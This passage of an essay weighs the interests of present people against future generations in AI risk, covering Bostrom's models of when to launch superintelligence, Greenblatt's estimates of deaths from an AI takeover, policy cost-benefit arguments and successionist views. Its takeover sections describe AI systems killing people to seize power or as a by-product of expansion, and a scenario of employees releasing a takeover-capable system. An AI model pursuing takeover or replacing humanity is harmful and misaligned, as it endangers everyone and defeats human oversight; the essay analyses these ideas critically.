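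Fading seems to matter less than this in ordinary lives. A six-year-old girl will have little in common with the woman she becomes at sixty, but most people would still think it bad for the girl if she were going to die at fifty-nine. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, so we don't know whether we would say the same about a gap that long.

Two other routes might help people who would die before a treatment for ageing arrived. *Cryonics* means storing a person's brain or whole body at a very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later doctors can revive them. The current method turns the water in the brain into a glass-like solid to avoid ice crystals, which would damage cells. Scientists disagree about whether revival will ever be possible. Someone would also have to keep the brain cold for decades or centuries and then want to revive the person. A catastrophe that destroyed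 civilisation would almost certainly destroy the stored brains and bodies too.

*Brain emulation*, or uploading, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a simulation of it on a computer. Even if the simulation were conscious, it would still be an open question whether the person scanned had survived or had only left behind someone very like her. The answer depends on what matters in survival.

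| What matters in survival | Would cryonics preserve it? | Would emulation preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Yes, if the memories survive | Yes, if the simulation is conscious and the link need not run through the original brain |
| Keeping the same brain | Yes, even without the memories | No |
| One stream of consciousness | Perhaps, if it can resume as it does after dreamless sleep | Perhaps, if surgeons replace the brain with electronic parts little by little |

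A clinic that can make one emulation can also make two. They would be two different people, so they can't both be the original woman. Parfit thought this showed that identity is not what matters in survival, because either emulation alone would have been as good as ordinary survival, and making a second can't make the outcome as bad as death.

Gustafsson and Kosonen ask how much such copies would be worth to her. Suppose she can have one copy that lives for four good years, or two copies that live for three good years each. Two copies would give her six years in total instead of four, but a lower average per copy. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue for adding up the years rather than averaging them. If the first copy keeps its four years and the clinic makes a second that lives for one, she has lost nothing. If the clinic then takes one year from the first copy and gives the second two more, each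 copy has three years, and the total rises from five to six.

This is Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox within a single life, and it has a similar result. Having an enormous number of copies whose lives were barely worth living could be better for her than having a few with wonderful lives. People who resist the original conclusion may want to resist this one too.

The choice between adding and averaging affects how strong prudential longtermism can be. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that prudential longtermism holds in a strong form if a person can expect at least 10,000 times as many years of life after the next century as during it. Stopping ageing would not be enough, because reaching that ratio would require a yearly risk of death of at most one in a million. Large numbers of emulations might be enough, even if emulation has only a small chance of working. People who already distrust arguments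 based on tiny chances of vast benefits will not accept this one.

### A worked example

The weaker form is much easier to meet, because it requires only more expected years of life after the next century than during it. On Gustafsson and Kosonen's figures, it holds for a 30-year-old American if she has more than about an 8 percent chance of receiving a treatment that stops ageing. One can judge whether that chance is plausible by estimating the probability of each condition and multiplying them.

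Bostrom assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left. If the risk of death were the same every year, the chance of living another *t* years would be about *e* to the power −*t*/40. That gives 78 percent for 10 years, 61 percent for 20 and 47 percent for 30. But real death rates start low and climb steeply with age. According to Arias and colleagues' table, Americans aged 40 have an average of 41 years left, and their chances of living another 10, 20 and 30 years are 97, 92 and 81 percent. The simple formula's estimates are much too low for the young and too high for the very old.

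For the other conditions, suppose there is:

- an 80 percent chance that AI has not killed everyone, which fits Hinton's higher estimate of the risk;
- a 50 percent chance that the treatment then works on adults;
- an 80 percent chance that the person can get it;
- a 90 percent chance that she remains the same person in the way that matters.

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29 percent. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the chance of being alive when the treatment arrives, and the figure in brackets is the chance that every condition holds.

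| Age today | Average years left | Treatment in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 98% (28%) | 96% (28%) | 90% (26%) |
| 60 | 24 | 88% (25%) | 67% (19%) | 29% (8%) |
| 80 | 9 | 44% (13%) | 4% (1%) | about 0 |

The survival chances come from American death rates in 2024, and a person's health could make her chances very different. The other four probabilities are invented. If the chance that the treatment works were 5 percent instead of 50, every figure in brackets would fall to a tenth, and everyone in the table would have less than a 3 percent chance.

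The conditions also affect one another. AI that could cure ageing within ten years might also be powerful enough to kill everyone in that time, so someone who expects a cure soon should perhaps put the chance of surviving AI below 80 percent. If AI develops slowly, there may be more time to make it safe, but more people will die of old age before a cure arrives. How much risk from AI it would be right to accept for an earlier cure is a separate question.

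Averages can make small chances look impressive. If the treatment arrives in 20 years, the 80-year-old has only a 1 percent chance of benefiting. But 1 percent of 1,400 years is 14 years, more than the nine she can otherwise expect. She may reasonably care more about the 99 percent chance that she won't benefit than about this average.

### Could people survive an AI takeover?

The example assumes that AI kills either everyone or no one, but a takeover might leave some people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that otherwise about 35 percent of people would die on average. Together, these estimates put the expected death toll from a takeover at about half of all people.

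Greenblatt considers three ways people might die. AI systems might kill them to win or keep power, or because they want people dead, which he thinks unlikely. People might also die as a by-product of rapid industrial growth, for example if AI systems built enough power plants and factories to boil the oceans. He thinks industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI had no motive at all to prevent it.

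But even a very weak motive might be enough, because sparing people would require so little of the AI. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. For comparison, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is about $100,000.

An AI might have a small motive to keep humans alive because its training left it with slight concern for people, or because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive would fail to save people from industrial growth at about 20 percent. It might fail because the AI is too impatient to accept a delay, is racing rival AIs, or never gets around to something it cares about so little. That leaves roughly a 70 percent chance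 that a small motive exists and is enough. The motive would protect people much less during the takeover, when killing them might help the AI win.

Some critics expect that either nearly everyone would live or nearly everyone would die. They argue that people would fight back rather than sit quietly while the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they collapse, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals. One critic compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89 percent of people.

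This is a good reason to doubt the intermediate outcomes, but it does not by itself refute the estimate that half would die, because an even chance of almost no deaths or almost total death also averages to half. That even chance would, however, make extinction or near-extinction about twice as likely as Greenblatt thinks. The relevant figure is the average share of people who die for someone who wants to live herself, and the chance of extinction for someone who hopes humanity will continue.

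A commenter on Greenblatt's notes puts the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The commenter thinks that if developers managed to make an AI value people for their own sake, they would also have managed to prevent a takeover. An AI with a distorted version of that goal might fill its computers with crude simulated humans who praised it all day. Replacing 85 percent with 15 percent in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70 percent to 12 percent.

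Neither number rests on much evidence, since nobody has observed an AI with that much power. People care a little about many things of no use to them, such as rare beetles and ancient ruins, so it isn't strange for a mind to have slight concern of this kind. But human concern comes from evolution and culture, and an AI might not acquire anything similar from its training. Greenblatt calls his notes speculative and thinks moderate disagreement about these numbers should rarely change what anyone does.

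### Alive but powerless

Survivors of a takeover could still lose most of what they hoped for. An AI that cared only slightly about keeping people alive might destroy the Earth's plants and animals and keep humans in a shelter. It would also decide whether they received treatment for ageing, and they could do nothing if it later lost interest in them.

Greenblatt counts some people as dead even if their bodies live on. If an AI rewired a woman's brain without her consent so that she adored the AI and wanted completely different things, he would treat this as her death. People who change gradually over a thousand years raise a similar worry, but the rewired woman would change all at once, and for someone else's purposes. Greenblatt also notes that some survivors might have lives as bad as death or worse.

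How much people would lose in a gentler takeover depends on what they care about. Suppose an AI killed nobody, cured diseases and left eight billion people in comfort on a healthy Earth, but used the rest of the galaxy for its own ends. Someone who wanted only a long and pleasant life might lose little, while someone who wanted people to govern themselves would permanently lose that. A longtermist who had hoped that humanity would settle the Milky Way would still call it an existential catastrophe.

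## Do present people and future generations call for the same decisions about AI?

A longtermist and someone who wants only a long and pleasant life would disagree about a gentle AI takeover, but both would lose what they want if AI killed everyone, so they share that reason to want safer AI. They may still want different decisions, because making AI safer can cost money or take time, and people who are going to die can wait only so long.

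### When safety costs money

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a simple case for spending more on safety. He had just joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, though he was unsure how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8.2 billion people). This estimate counts only people alive today, so someone who sees no loss in future generations never existing can accept it.

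Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case in the terms that governments already use. American agencies estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The US Department of Transportation uses values from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley take the lowest and reason as follows:

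1. A ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. It would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
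4. If all the benefits came ten years after the costs, a discount rate of 7 percent a year would reduce this to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life the programme would save would go to Americans who are already alive, which makes it worth $517 billion to them alone. Even if they cared only about themselves, they could want their government to pay for it.

The estimate of 0.1 percentage points has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 percent over the decade, so the programme would have to prevent roughly one in eighteen of these catastrophes. They think this estimate is low and that 0.5 percentage points is a better guess. Most of the money would go on pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On their figures, the benefits to living Americans alone would justify the cost of the AI spending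 if it lowered the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000.

This argument also has a limit, because people will pay only so much for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley think the usual longtermist argument has no such limit. If losing future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, even for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would vote out a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley instead recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would add projects that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

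One critic replies that people who aren't longtermists would also condemn a generation for letting humanity die out. If so, a government could give extinction some extra weight without going to extremes. Even people who disagree about this can agree that governments should spend more than they do now.

### When safety costs time

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, delaying it by seven weeks would lose as many lives as Gowers's 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk would save. Someone who counts only present people therefore has a reason to make AI safer and also a reason to hurry.

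Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people who already exist, unlike his main argument in *Astronomical Waste*. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a heart patient is considering. The patient may die on the table, but will die fairly soon without the operation. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, they have 1,400 years if things go well and none if AI kills everyone. If *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

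(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. Bostrom calculates that these limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent if each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now.

The 97 percent figure assumes that an AI that spares people will also give them the treatment for ageing. If the chance of this is only 36 percent, as the invented probabilities in the earlier worked example imply, and people otherwise have their usual 40 years, the average after a safe launch is about 530 years and the limit is still 92 percent. If the chance is 3.6 percent, the average is 89 years and the limit falls to 55 percent. So even a modest chance of a very long life can justify a large risk, if people want only to maximise their expected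 years.

### How long should present people wait?

"Now or never" leaves out the choice that matters most in practice, which is to launch later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom models this with four quantities:

- *m*₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent;
- *m*₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent;
- *p*₀, the probability that AI would kill everyone if people launched it today;
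- *r*, the rate at which safety research reduces that probability.

After *t* years, the risk has fallen to *p* = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). A little more waiting lowers this risk at the rate *rp*. But people die at the rate *m*₀ in the meantime, and they lose the long lives they would have had if the launch had succeeded, which has probability 1 − *p*. Against that loss, they get to live through the waiting time itself, which adds a small benefit, *m*₁, when we measure everything in units of 1,400 years. The best moment to launch is when the gain from more waiting equals the net cost:

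*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should stop waiting, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. People should then launch when the risk reaches 18.6 percent, which takes about eight months. Waiting a year at the start would cut the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year and lose an 80 percent chance of a successful launch, which is also a loss of two percentage points when averaged over everyone.

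These people would lose fairly little from a mistake about the date. On the same assumptions, their life expectancy is 1,121 years with the best delay, 1,094 with a five-year delay and 1,023 with a ten-year delay. The ten-year delay shortens their life expectancy by about 9 percent and reduces the risk of extinction to 7 percent.

The constant death rate of 2.5 percent is also too high for the near future. Sixty-two million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion is a rate of about 0.76 percent. With that rate, the formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged. But a person who cares only about existing people could still reasonably want to wait much longer than Bostrom's main example suggests. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

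The best wait is longest when safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. With a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting reduces it too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent a year, because most of the risk is soon gone.

He then adds three complications. A discount rate of 3 percent a year gives people less reason to rush, since most of the extra centuries are far away. If life after the launch is twice as good, they have more reason to rush. Finally, he assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. The table gives the best delay when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the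 assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count years of life only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount future years by 3% a year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year is worth less | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

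### Present people do not all want the same date

Old and young people would prefer different launch dates, which the averages don't show. At current American death rates, and with the same starting risk of 20 percent falling by a tenth each year, a selfish 80-year-old would do best to launch immediately, a 60-year-old to wait about six years, and a 30-year-old to wait nearly twenty. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a gamble than people who are comfortable.

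Many theories of justice give extra weight to whoever is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching advanced AI earlier, because the old and the sick are badly off and cannot wait for a safer launch. His argument is weaker if the poor would be the last to receive the medical treatments that AI makes possible.

One could object that a person of eighty has already had a full life, so justice should favour the young. On this view, years beyond about seventy add little to a life. Bostrom replies that old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even with these problems, most old people seem to want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over, more than two-thirds would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

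Concern for relatives also affects when people want AI to be launched. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are alive today, but people who haven't been born yet can't want an earlier launch for their grandmothers' sake.

### Pausing late

Bostrom thinks any pause should come after developers have built a system that is ready to launch. Researchers could then study the real system, and even use it to help with their work, instead of guessing from weaker ones. He assumes that the risk would fall fastest at the start of such a pause, at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, and more slowly after that. These rates are guesses, but if they were right, a risk of 20 percent would fall to about 10.5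 percent in 1.3 years.

In Bostrom's model, the best pause is also 1.3 years if such a system exists today and its risk starts at 20 percent. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 5 percent and over six years if it starts at 80 percent. If the system is still five years away, the best course is to shorten that wait as much as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

A fixed launch date would be a poor plan if researchers could test the system along the way. In Bostrom's model with tests, the launch comes sooner if the system keeps passing them and later if it keeps failing. For a system that is ready today, the average wait is 1.4 years if its true starting risk is 1 percent and 8.9 years if that risk is 99 percent. But the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

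Better medicine would reduce the harm of waiting. If a system with a starting risk of 50 percent is ready and other research has already stopped people from ageing, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it is almost 15 years. Commenters on a forum where Bostrom posted the paper objected that he never estimates how likely such medicine is. He answered that progress had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late.

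He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI development into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on large AI systems, making progress explosive when the ban ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

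The kind of pause determines which of these dangers are serious. A company with a few months' lead could use that time to work on safety, and its pause would end by itself when a rival caught up. An international ban would be harder for rivals to evade but also harder to lift. Critics find some of the dangers far-fetched, and Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. He acknowledges that campaigns for a pause could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research.

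### Consent, and gains for a few

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can agree to an operation, but eight billion people have not agreed to the launch of superintelligence. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

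When a forum commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform whoever decides. That defends the analysis, but the comparison with surgery is still misleading in one respect, because an operation endangers only the patient. An 80-year-old who launched superintelligence for her own benefit would also endanger every child in the world.

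Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He suspects that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if they were dying. But people clearly want things besides more good years for themselves, such as a world that continues after them.

Bostrom allows in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of people who die. Another objection, from a commenter, is that the simplest model then treats two offers alike. In one, AI has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. In the other, it is certain to kill 97 percent of people, and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second offer monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about posterity should think the first is worse, because the second is certain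 to leave survivors who could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable on that basis. His later models allow for the lower value of extra years, and he discusses fairness separately. He added that killing people chosen at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is a fair point about killing, but it seems less persuasive about the people who launch the system, because they would be knowingly exposing everyone else to a risk of death, not just letting something happen.

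### What if present people also care about posterity?

The sharpest disagreement is about leaving out future generations. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. For people who had 40 years left and could live another 1,400 if the gamble succeeded, a 3 percent chance of success would have been enough. If our ancestors had taken such a gamble, we would almost certainly not be here.

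Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He worked out its implications, as his earlier papers did for an impersonal view, because it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view. He also states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for which questions he chooses to study first. Philosophers often examine one view at a time, and doing so is not dishonest. But a paper that offers a slogan for AI developers invites readers to treat its conclusions as advice, and Bostrom concedes that people may quote it that way.

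He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared only about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That seems right, but many views fall between those two. Most people would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if they would not give up everything to prevent it.

A small change to Bostrom's model shows what a moderate concern for posterity would do. This extension is only an illustration and does not come from his paper. Let *V* be the value that the average living person places on humanity's survival, measured in years of their own life. We then add the following term to their life expectancy and look for the delay that makes the total as large as possible:

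*V*(1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*))

If *V* is 1,400, people care as much about humanity's survival as about all of the long life they hope for. The table again assumes Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent and a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year.

| *V*, in years of life per living person | Best delay | Risk at launch | People now alive who die first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 years | 18.6% | 2% |
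| 140 | 1.4 years | 17% | 4% |
| 1,400 | 7 years | 9.5% | 16% |
| 14,000 | 28 years | 1.1% | 50% |
| 1 million | 80 years | 0.004% | 86% |

The last row is close to the impersonal view. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, 100 trillion, is about 12,500 for each person now alive. If each life lasts eighty years, that is about a million years of life per person now alive.

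A person does not have to be a longtermist to want a substantial delay. Another commenter asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In this example, they could wait almost 11 years, which would reduce the risk from 20 percent to 6.4 percent.

The table leaves out every other danger to humanity. While people waited for safer AI, a war or an engineered plague might kill everyone, and a successful superintelligence might have prevented it. Suppose such dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year before the launch and none afterwards. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival should then launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9 percent. That would take 29 years, so the 80-year delay in the last row would be far too long even for them.

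A delay of nearly thirty years would still be very hard on people alive today. At Bostrom's death rate, about half of them would die before superintelligence was launched. If only superintelligence could have stopped their ageing, some four billion people would have lost the chance of a much longer life, largely for the sake of people who do not yet exist.

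## What is left to care about for someone who expects AI to end human life?

Choosing a launch date makes sense only if waiting improves the odds of survival. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone whatever the date may still have something to care about, even if they feel that there is nothing left to choose or care about. Hardly anyone is completely certain of extinction, and even a person who was certain might care about when it happened and what came after it.

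### A small chance that humanity survives

Suppose a pessimist thinks humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving AI, and an optimist thinks it has a 50 percent chance. Each can do something that raises the chance by one percentage point. If *V* is the value of survival, the expected gain is the same for both:

- pessimist: (0.02 − 0.01) × *V* = 0.01*V*
- optimist: (0.51 − 0.50) × *V* = 0.01*V*

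Each percentage point cut from the risk that AI ends human life would save 82 million lives on average, counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive. So someone who expects AI to end human life has at least as much reason to want a one-point cut as someone who expects humanity to survive.

Progress can be hard to feel when the chance of survival is tiny. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's prospects were so bad that doubling them would take them from 0 percent to 0 percent, after rounding. He proposed that people measure progress in *log odds* instead. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of progress.

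| Change in the chance of survival | Expected gain | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.001*V* | 1.00 bit |
| 1% to 2% | 0.01*V* | 1.01 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 0.01*V* | 0.06 bits |
| 98% to 99% | 0.01*V* | 1.01 bits |

Yudkowsky called this helping humanity to die with more dignity. He published the idea on April Fools' Day, but in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recalls hearing him say nearly all of it on other days.

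Expected value is a better guide than log odds to whether a project is worth doing at all. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving and a project would double it. That adds one bit of log odds, but it saves only 8,200 living people on average. If the same effort could save 20,000 people from malaria, someone who cares only about people now alive should choose the malaria work.

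Log odds are more useful than probabilities when success needs many separate contributions. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and ten projects each double them, they end at 1,024 to 999, a chance of just over 50 percent. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points and the last adds almost 17. But the projects would have the same combined effect in any order, so it would be strange to give the last one the most credit.

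One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the measure can mislead when a plan's effects are uncertain. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5 percent chance of survival, while another is equally likely to leave it with 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The second plan gives a 0.55 percent chance overall, so anyone who wants people to survive should prefer it. But its average log odds equal those of a fixed 0.32 percent chance, so a person who maximised average log odds would choose the first plan, with about four million fewer expected survivors. A defender replied that log odds are a short-term guide for people who expect many more opportunities to improve the odds. Similarly, a gambler who plans to keep playing shouldn't stake everything on one favourable bet.

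How much a pessimist can achieve also depends on how a year of effort changes the odds of survival. If it improves them by a tenth of a bit, or about 7 percent, it raises a 50 percent chance to 51.7 percent but a 1 percent chance to only 1.07 percent, so the optimist gains about 24 times as much. Yudkowsky seems to think of effort in this way. He wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival looked about as likely as not, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

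Ladish accepts the strategy but finds the slogan depressing, since "dying with dignity" usually means that a patient has stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player does this by working out which unlikely draws could still win the game and preparing for them. A leading alignment researcher also told Ladish that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt their motivation. Critics of Ladish's slogan reply that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person who wrongly thinks he has found the only one may act recklessly.

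Yudkowsky had warned against a similar mistake, in which someone with a clever scheme may reason that everyone will die if it fails, so he may as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky thinks people who do this once go on doing it whenever they meet an unwelcome fact. If each assumption has an even chance of being true, a plan that relies on five of them has about a 3 percent chance of fitting the real world.

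In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) calls for an international ban on making AI more capable, with specialised chips gathered in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He argues that half-measures, such as shutting down 5 percent of AI research, would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save a proportionate number of people. He thinks violence against AI companies would also fail, because other researchers and companies would carry on.

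A petition could make an effective treaty a little more likely, even though a treaty that left out one major country might protect nobody. So people can still count progress in bits, as long as they count the chance of an effective treaty and not the amount of research they have stopped.

Dying slightly later is also worth something. If AI were certain to kill everyone, delaying it by a year would give people a total of 8.2 billion more years of life, as much as saving 205 million people who would each live another forty years. Bostrom's concern that delay would deny people cures wouldn't apply, because AI that was certain to kill everyone couldn't cure anyone.

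### A world with AI and no people

If AI systems outlive humanity, the future could still be better or worse. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on human extinction, notes that Yudkowsky's position does not depend on preserving biological humans. He fears that nearly all the AI systems people might build would produce a universe with far less of what makes ours worth having. Bostrom has described an "uninhabited society" with advanced technology and complex structures but nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

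Some imaginary worlds help to show what makes the difference.

| What AI does after people are gone | Is anyone conscious? | Do their lives go well? | Does anything humans valued continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the galaxy with factories | No | – | No |
| Maintains every museum and plays symphonies in empty halls | No | – | Only the objects and sounds |
| Runs minds that suffer as they work | Yes | No | No |
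| Runs contented minds with interests we could not understand | Yes | Yes | Only happiness |
| Runs happy minds that study mathematics, make music and love one another | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without consciousness, it is hard to see whom anything could be good for. Someone who thinks beauty is valuable in itself might still prefer the empty concert halls to the factories. But a world with consciousness can also be worse than an empty one, as the world of suffering minds would be. A utilitarian would value the contented minds as much as equally happy people, while someone who mainly loves human culture would value them little more than the factories.

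Scheffler's four reasons for caring about future generations help explain why AI might be a disappointing successor to humanity. The first is our interest in having successors, which AI could partly satisfy. A mathematician's theorem would be as useful to conscious machines as to people, but Clara's cure for a childhood disease would be useless in a world without children.

Love of humanity is harder to transfer to AI. Parents who had lost their daughter would not take comfort in hearing that a cleverer child had moved into her room. AI might be better able to carry on the particular things people value, if it did more than store them. Machines that joked and quarrelled in Welsh would come closer to keeping the language alive than machines that only stored recordings of it.

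Reciprocity between humans and an AI successor depends on how the AI came to inherit the world. Any AI successor would owe its existence to us, as our grandchildren will. But a commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* finds it hard to regard "anyone who would murder me as a worthy successor". The commenter would not mind if humanity gradually turned into something else, since people already alter their bodies with transplants and laser surgery. Such a change might not count as extinction, because it would leave descendants.

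Given Scheffler's reasons, Ben could be glad if the AI that killed him went on to prove theorems and write songs, and still think the exchange was terrible.

### Should people welcome their replacement?

*Successionism* is the view that it could be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its best-known defender is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from experience. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports a talk in which he called AI the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe and set out four claims:

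1. The world has no consensus about what should happen.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
3. That intelligence will surpass today's human intelligence.
4. Power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents.

These predictions do not imply that the result would be good. Being certain that a landslide will bury their village gives the villagers no reason to welcome it. It is also odd to urge people not to resist something nobody can prevent.

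According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, and that systems we hold in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors. If AI systems are conscious, people may well owe them decent treatment, but that doesn't require letting them replace us. The argument may also be a reason not to build such systems until people are ready to treat them well.

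*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. A founding text from 2022, which *Unpicking Extinction* quotes, recommends "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". It adds that there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. The text offers little support for this claim. Even if it were right, conscious beings need not be happy. Animals, for example, evolved to feel a lot of pain because it helps them survive.

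Other people reach similar conclusions out of concern for well-being, though some stop far short of wanting people gone. One writer on a forum for effective altruists says AI killing everyone would be a devastating tragedy, and that he does not want AI to replace him by force. But he thinks a civilisation of AI systems could still have great value, so the loss would be smaller than Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste implies. He concludes that a slightly higher risk of extinction might sometimes be worth accepting, because advanced AI could save so many people now alive.

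AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks both kinds of successionism but considers the compassionate kind more dangerous. Readers credit the essay, which appeared on September 9, 2026, to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Its central argument is about total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of well-being:

1. Well-being counts equally, whoever has it.
2. AI systems may turn out to be conscious, and to get far more pleasure than humans from the same energy.
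3. In that case, giving resources to AI systems would produce more well-being than giving them to people.
4. So if people's survival stood in the way, a utilitarian should let humanity go.

Philosophers have long made this kind of objection with an imaginary "utility monster", which gets so much pleasure from everything that utilitarians would have to let it take whatever everyone else has. Hendrycks thinks AI could make the monster real. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries". Hendrycks notes that the two discuss a compromise that would give super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent, and he compares the human share to a terrarium.

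Future choices might not be as clear as one between people and AI. In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in control. Utilitarian employees of an AI company think this will prevent an enormous amount of happiness in the universe, so they release a system that can take over. They could consider the risk worth taking without wanting anyone to die.

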